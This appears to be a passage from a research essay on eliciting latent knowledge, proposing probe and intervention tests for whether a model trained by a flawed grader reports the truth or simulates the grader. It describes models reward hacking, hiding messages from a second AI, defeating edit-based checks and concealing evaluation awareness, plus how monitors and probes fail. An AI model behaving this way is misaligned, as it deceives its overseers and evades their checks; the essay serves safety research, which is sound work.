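| Restaurant stories (Prakash and colleagues) | A story character's | No extra training | Yes, the question | Yes, from swaps | No |
| Anna's cup (Steele and colleagues) | A story character's | No extra training | Yes, the question | Yes, from swaps and removals | No |
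| Alice's opinions (Farquhar and colleagues) | A character's in the prompt | No extra training | Sometimes | No | No |
| Quirky models (Mallen and colleagues) | An invented persona's | Yes, half the data | Yes, the name | A little | No |
| Role-play (Sturgeon and colleagues) | A historical person's | No | Usually, the persona prompt | No | No |
| Mistaken users (Pandey, Shapira and colleagues) | The user's | Unclear | The user states the belief | Some | No |
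| Weak graders (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues) | A smaller model's | No | Usually not | No | No |

The models trained by weak graders learned in the way most similar to how a human simulator would learn, but nobody probed them for the grader's belief or intervened on it. The story experiments provide the best causal evidence, but their questions specify whose view the model should report. A good test would apply the methods from the story experiments to a model trained by a flawed grader.

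*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* gives a practical explanation for the last column. Researchers can't measure progress on questions that human experts find too hard, because they don't have the correct answers to score a method against.

### Reading both beliefs and changing which one the model reports

Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether programs work. The grader never reads the programs, only a report on whether they passed some tests, and rewards the model for agreeing with the report. Tests can miss a bug, and a faulty test can fail a sound program, so there are four kinds of case:

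| Program | Test result | Does it work? | Grader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Passed | Yes | It works |
| Broken | Failed | No | It doesn't work |
| Broken | Passed, because the tests miss the bug | No | It works |
| Sound | Failed, because a test is faulty | Yes | It doesn't work |

The bottom two rows are the disagreement set, but researchers need the top two as well. On the disagreement set alone, the truth and the grader's belief are opposites, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. With equal numbers of examples from all four rows, the grader's belief doesn't predict the truth, so a probe that detects only one would score at chance on the other.

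Researchers would train one probe for the model's own judgment and another for the grader's belief, then test both on new programs. The prompt should contain the program but not the test report, because otherwise the probe for the grader's belief could succeed by finding the word "passed". Without the report, the model has to work out which bugs the tests would miss, something it could have learned from past ratings.

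To check the probe for the grader's belief, researchers could add a bug report to the prompt and vary whether the grader has seen it. The probe's reading should change only if the grader has seen the report. Models can make this distinction for story characters. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini what colour a character believed an object to be, then had someone repaint it. When the character saw the repainting, the model switched to the new colour in 91% of cases, and when the character didn't see it, the model kept the old colour in 84% of cases.

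The truth probe needs a suitable layer, because late layers may encode the answer the model is about to give. Mallen and colleagues made their rule for the earliest informative layer precise by choosing the first layer where:

AUROC of the layer − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC − 0.5)

If the best layer scores 0.90, the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. Varied wording helps show that a probe isn't relying on one phrase, but not every method works with it. In Mistral 7B, contrast-consistent search recovered 67% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts when all questions had the same format, and none of it when the format varied. Logistic regression on contrast pairs dropped only from 87% to 83%.

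Next, the researchers would check whether the model's answers on the disagreement set follow the truth or the grader's belief. They should ask the same questions of a copy of the model saved before the graded training, because a model can contradict a truth probe even when no grader is involved. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) describes a model that assigned high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, although a probe indicated the opposite. It attributes many such mismatches to different pathways for making predictions, rather than to the model intending to say something it represents as false.

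The last step is to intervene on whatever selects between the two beliefs. When a prompt about Anna's cup ended without asking for anyone's view, the models gave the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. A human simulator would instead give the grader's view when asked only "Does this program work?" Researchers would therefore look for a small set of directions whose removal makes the model answer such questions truthfully.

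Researchers could find candidate representations by asking the model what someone who had read the whole program would conclude, and comparing the activations with those for the plain question. This works only if the model sometimes answers the longer question correctly. If it never does, they could compare the model with a copy from before the graded training, although the two may differ in many other ways.

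The four kinds of program also provide a control. Removing the right directions should change "yes" to "no" for broken programs that passed, change "no" to "yes" for sound programs that failed, and leave the other answers alone. An intervention that only made the model say "no" more often would correct the answers for the first group but introduce errors in others. Researchers should also check that the directions work with other wordings. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the router that Steele and colleagues found for "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

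The possible results on the disagreement set are:

| Truth probe finds | Belief probe finds | Model's answer | Answer after the intervention | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | The grader's belief | The truth | Not needed | The model is truthful on these questions |
| The truth | The grader's belief | The grader's belief | The truth | The model simulates the grader and still represents the truth |
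| The truth | The grader's belief | The grader's belief | No change | Both are present, but the researchers haven't found what selects between them |
| The truth | Nothing | The grader's belief | No change | The model may have learned the mistakes without representing the grader |
| The grader's belief | The grader's belief | The grader's belief | The truth | The model stores both views in a shared format |
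| The grader's belief, or nothing | The grader's belief, or nothing | The grader's belief | No change | The model may not represent the truth at all |

A model that gives truthful answers in the test might still be simulating a better-informed grader. The Alignment Research Center considered training a model on the judgments of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping the model would generalise to the truth. The model could instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in the series, who could still miss some kinds of tampering.

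A model may also be truthful on some subjects and simulate its grader on others. For example, it might report crashes truthfully but follow the grader on security flaws. The Center expects such mixtures if a system represents the world in several ways and learns to translate only some of them. Researchers should therefore report results for each kind of program as well as the average.

### When the model never represents the truth

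The last row shows a silent failure, in which the model has learned to judge programs roughly as the tests do and never determines whether they work. A developer who looked for conflicts between the truth probe and the model's answers would find none, just as they would if the model were truthful.

Researchers can use the disagreement set to distinguish these cases because they know the correct answers. But if a truth probe scores low on it, they can't tell whether the model doesn't represent the truth or the probe failed to find it.

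Researchers could test whether the model knows the program is broken by giving it a task that depends on the truth, such as predicting the program's output for an input that triggers the bug. If the model correctly predicts a crash, it can work out that the program is broken, so a better probe might find this knowledge. If it can't predict the crash under any prompt they try, it probably doesn't know, though they may not have found the right prompt. The model might also work it out only when the task requires it, in which case a probe would find nothing while the model was judging the program for the grader.

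Researchers should also run the whole test on a model that they know represents the truth but answers as a flawed grader would. If the test fails on that model, its failure on other models is weak evidence about them. Quirky models are the obvious candidates, but the fine-tuning method matters. Mallen and colleagues trained some models in two ways, once with low-rank adaptation and once by changing all the weights. On average, their best probe recovered 76% of the gap in these models after low-rank adaptation and 69% after full training. The modest drop suggests that the truth remained readable for reasons other than the light fine-tuning.

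Fixing a real silent failure would require changing how the model is trained rather than improving the probe. As *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues, the model would need to learn from something other than people's answers, for example by predicting sensor data. For the programs, this might mean training the model to predict what happens when they run.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model stores information it might need later because it reads a story before the question. For the same reason, pretraining on text may already teach a model to track both what a program does and what others think it does. But if later training rewards the grader's view on every question, there is less pressure on the model to keep computing what the program does.

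### Two situations that look the same to the grader

The Alignment Research Center's review of proposed solutions includes a test that holds the grader's belief fixed. It uses pairs of situations that give the grader identical evidence but differ in fact, such as one where a diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen but a hacked camera still shows it in place. Unlike a human simulator, a direct translator gives different answers in the two situations.

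For the programs, researchers could pair a sound program with a broken one that passes the same tests because the expected outputs are hard-coded, then compare both the truth probe's readings and the model's answers. If the reading changes but the answer doesn't, the model may represent a difference that doesn't show in its answers. The two programs should differ as little as possible, and researchers need many different pairs, because the probe might otherwise react to a feature of the code unrelated to whether it works.

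Several contestants proposed using this idea in training, by rewarding a reporter for giving more varied answers or for being more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose the grader would be 95% sure that the diamond is there. The reporter says "there" 95% of the time and "gone" 5% of the time, depending on some arbitrary detail of the state. If its two answers to a pair are independent, the results would be:

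| Reporter | Same answer to both | Different answers, both right | Different answers, both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Human simulator | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random reporter | 90.5% | 4.75% | 4.75% |

The random reporter's answers vary independently of whether there was a theft. Researchers who know which diamond is missing can detect this by checking whether the answers differ in the right direction, but a training method that rewards only variation can't detect it.

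Other contestants proposed rewarding only useful variation. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the predictor's activations, and the reporter would be rewarded if its answers helped. But the reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions that the grader can't settle. Restricting the reporter to short, consistent answers would make this harder, but it could still hide a message in details that don't affect anything else, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

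Another proposal used a series of thefts in which the thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond, and raises the screen faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the grader sees nothing unusual. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth thefts in much the same way, while a human simulator would switch to saying that the diamond was safe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's activations change only slightly.

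This assumes that similar activations represent similar situations. If the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would change the activations only slightly, even though it greatly changed the facts they represent. A direct translator would then give very different answers for similar activations, and the penalty could favour the simulator.

One proposal was to look for computations in the reporter that resemble a model of human behaviour, which is similar to probing for the grader's belief. The Center replied with a counterexample in which the reporter contains the same simulation, scrambled so that no other model could use it. A belief probe that finds nothing would therefore not rule out simulation.

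The other proposal was to edit the predictor's state until the reporter changed one answer, then check whether its other answers changed sensibly. A reporter could defeat this test by checking one part of the state for signs of editing. If it found any, it would use the edit to choose a hypothetical situation, then answer as a person in that situation would. Its answers would be consistent even though the edit had not changed the predictor's knowledge of the diamond. An intervention that makes a model answer truthfully is more convincing if it also changes what the model does in tasks that depend on the truth.

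These counterexamples are mainly about training methods. Each reporter passes the test because training rewards anything that passes, and an unhelpful way of passing may be simpler than direct translation. If developers use the paired situations only after training, the model hasn't been trained to pass, so a good result is more informative. This advantage shrinks if they keep retraining the model or discarding versions until one passes.

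### How many flagged answers would be wrong

A probe that works well on a balanced set of test questions can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 follow a mistaken grader and 950 are sound, and a probe classifies 90% of each group correctly. The probe flags 45 of the 50 bad answers but also 95 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags, about a third, are correct.

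In general:

share of flags that are correct = b · s / [b · s + (1 − b) · f]

Here b is the share of answers that are bad (0.05 in the example), s is the share of bad answers the probe flags (0.9), and f is the share of sound answers it flags (0.1). If only 5 answers in 1,000 were bad, about 4% of the flags would be correct.

How much a second check helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first check's. They are independent if the second check is equally likely to flag a sound answer whether or not the first one flagged it, and equally likely to miss a bad answer whether or not the first one missed it. The table is for a second check that is also right 90% of the time on sound answers and 90% of the time on bad ones.

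| Which answers to flag | Bad answers flagged (of 50) | Sound answers flagged (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the first check flags | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Those both flag, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Those both flag, if the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Those both flag, with identical errors | 45 | 95 | 32% |
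| Those either flags, with independent errors | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |

If the two checks' errors are independent, requiring both to flag an answer raises the share of flags that are correct from about a third to about four fifths, and misses only four or five more of the bad answers. Requiring only one flag catches nearly all the bad answers but leaves far more answers to review. The extra review may be worthwhile when a missed error would do serious harm, as it would for the vault.

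Developers can measure how independent the checks are by running them on answers they already know to be sound. If each check wrongly flags 10% of these answers, both would flag the same 1% or so if they were independent. A much higher overlap would mean that the checks share a weakness. Two probes trained on the same labels probably share one, since popular misconceptions could mislead both.

A different kind of method might make different errors. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. The paper contrasts this persona with a separate decoder trained to interpret the activations, because the persona has direct access to the model's internal states.

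Another method turns activations into readable text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The researchers rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description had to carry information about the activation. They did not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

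All these methods could fail together on the answers that matter most. If the model has not detected that a program is broken, its activations contain nothing about the bug for a probe, a persona or a decoder to find. Running the program would still reveal the bug, so at least one check should use evidence from outside the model.

### Where a disagreement set could come from

The test needs questions that the grader gets wrong but the researchers can answer. Researchers can get them by hiding part of the evidence from the grader, setting a short time limit, or hiring graders without the relevant training, while experts supply the correct answers. Bowman and colleagues called this approach "sandwiching" in 2022 because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. Mallen and colleagues relate their own experiments to it.

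Researchers can also write rules that imitate plausible human mistakes. Several of the rules that determine Bob's answers work this way:

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the author's first name is right |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Yes, if it appears in the accompanying passage |
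| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of positive words |

These rules are easy to apply to thousands of questions, but researchers must check that the model has learned them. The quirky models had difficulty learning Bob's mistakes about capitals and authors, so their answers in his contexts were often still right. A test for human simulation would be uninformative on such questions because the model isn't simulating anyone.

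In 2023, Roger and colleagues introduced a benchmark that resembles the vault example more closely. As Mallen and colleagues describe it, models learn from several stand-ins for an outcome, and the methods being tested can use only examples where these stand-ins are accurate. The methods must then predict the real outcome where the stand-ins are wrong. In the vault example, the camera picture would be a stand-in for the diamond's safety.

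Simulated environments are another source, because the builder of a simulation can record what really happens in it. The Alignment Research Center doubts that developers could build enough simulations that closely resemble the real world. A model might also learn to be truthful in simulations but simulate its grader elsewhere.

Hindered graders and simulations both produce questions that some person could have answered correctly, so a model that passed might be imitating that person. To rule this out, researchers need answers that don't depend on human judgment. Records can provide some, such as whether a blog post was written by a man, which people were bad at guessing. Measurements, experimental results and events that happened after the graders made their predictions could provide others, as long as the model has some way to arrive at the answers.

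Machine-checked proofs go further because they can settle questions that no human has settled. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

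The hypothesis itself would be a poor test question. Most mathematicians already expected it to be true, so a model that reported their opinion would give the right answer. The intermediate steps of such a proof are more promising. Researchers could take statements that the computer has checked, change some so that they become provably false, and ask mathematicians to judge the mixture without seeing the proof. The statements they misjudged would form a disagreement set.

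This would have several limits. The computer checks a formal statement, so an error in translating it into English could make the label wrong. A model might have no view on a difficult statement until it had worked through the proof. A model trained after a result was published could have memorized it, which researchers could avoid by using unpublished results.

A more basic difficulty is that developers can train a model on mathematics with rewards from the proof checker, which doesn't share a human grader's misconceptions. The model could then be truthful about theorems but simulate its graders on history or medicine, where people rated its answers. A disagreement set is most informative if its questions come from subjects the flawed grader rated during training. Proofs would be better for checking whether a truth probe works beyond human knowledge than for showing whether a model simulates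 its graders on other subjects.

### Current practice

AI companies already use some of the tools this test would need, mostly to detect misconduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, an automated investigation and, finally, people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed evaluations, monitoring and adversarial audits as ways to measure alignment more broadly.

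*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined three open models on three sets of tasks. The models exploited flaws in the scoring, copied remembered solutions or otherwise cheated in 50% to 96% of attempts. The researchers compared average activations on simple coding examples and found a direction that accompanied this behaviour. The direction also responded to ordinary text about cheating and gaming a metric. Probes based on this direction caught some cases that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed.

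A model that games its grader and a human simulator both do what earns a reward instead of what the developer wants. But a probe for cheating might not respond to a simulator. The model that judges programs by predicting their test results isn't breaking a rule or hiding anything, so it may not represent what it is doing as cheating.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited it using their method for describing activations in text. They found cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and confirmed them with independent methods. Representing that an evaluation is taking place is different from representing what the evaluator believes, but the same method could be used to look for both.

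The company's interpretability team has since made such work a priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has shifted from mainly trying to fully understand how neural networks work to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it riskier to rely on their words alone. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

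A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards problems on which it could measure progress. Human simulation could be such a problem if researchers built a good disagreement set. Software would be a practical place to start, because developers can run a program to see whether it works and can choose which results a grader sees.
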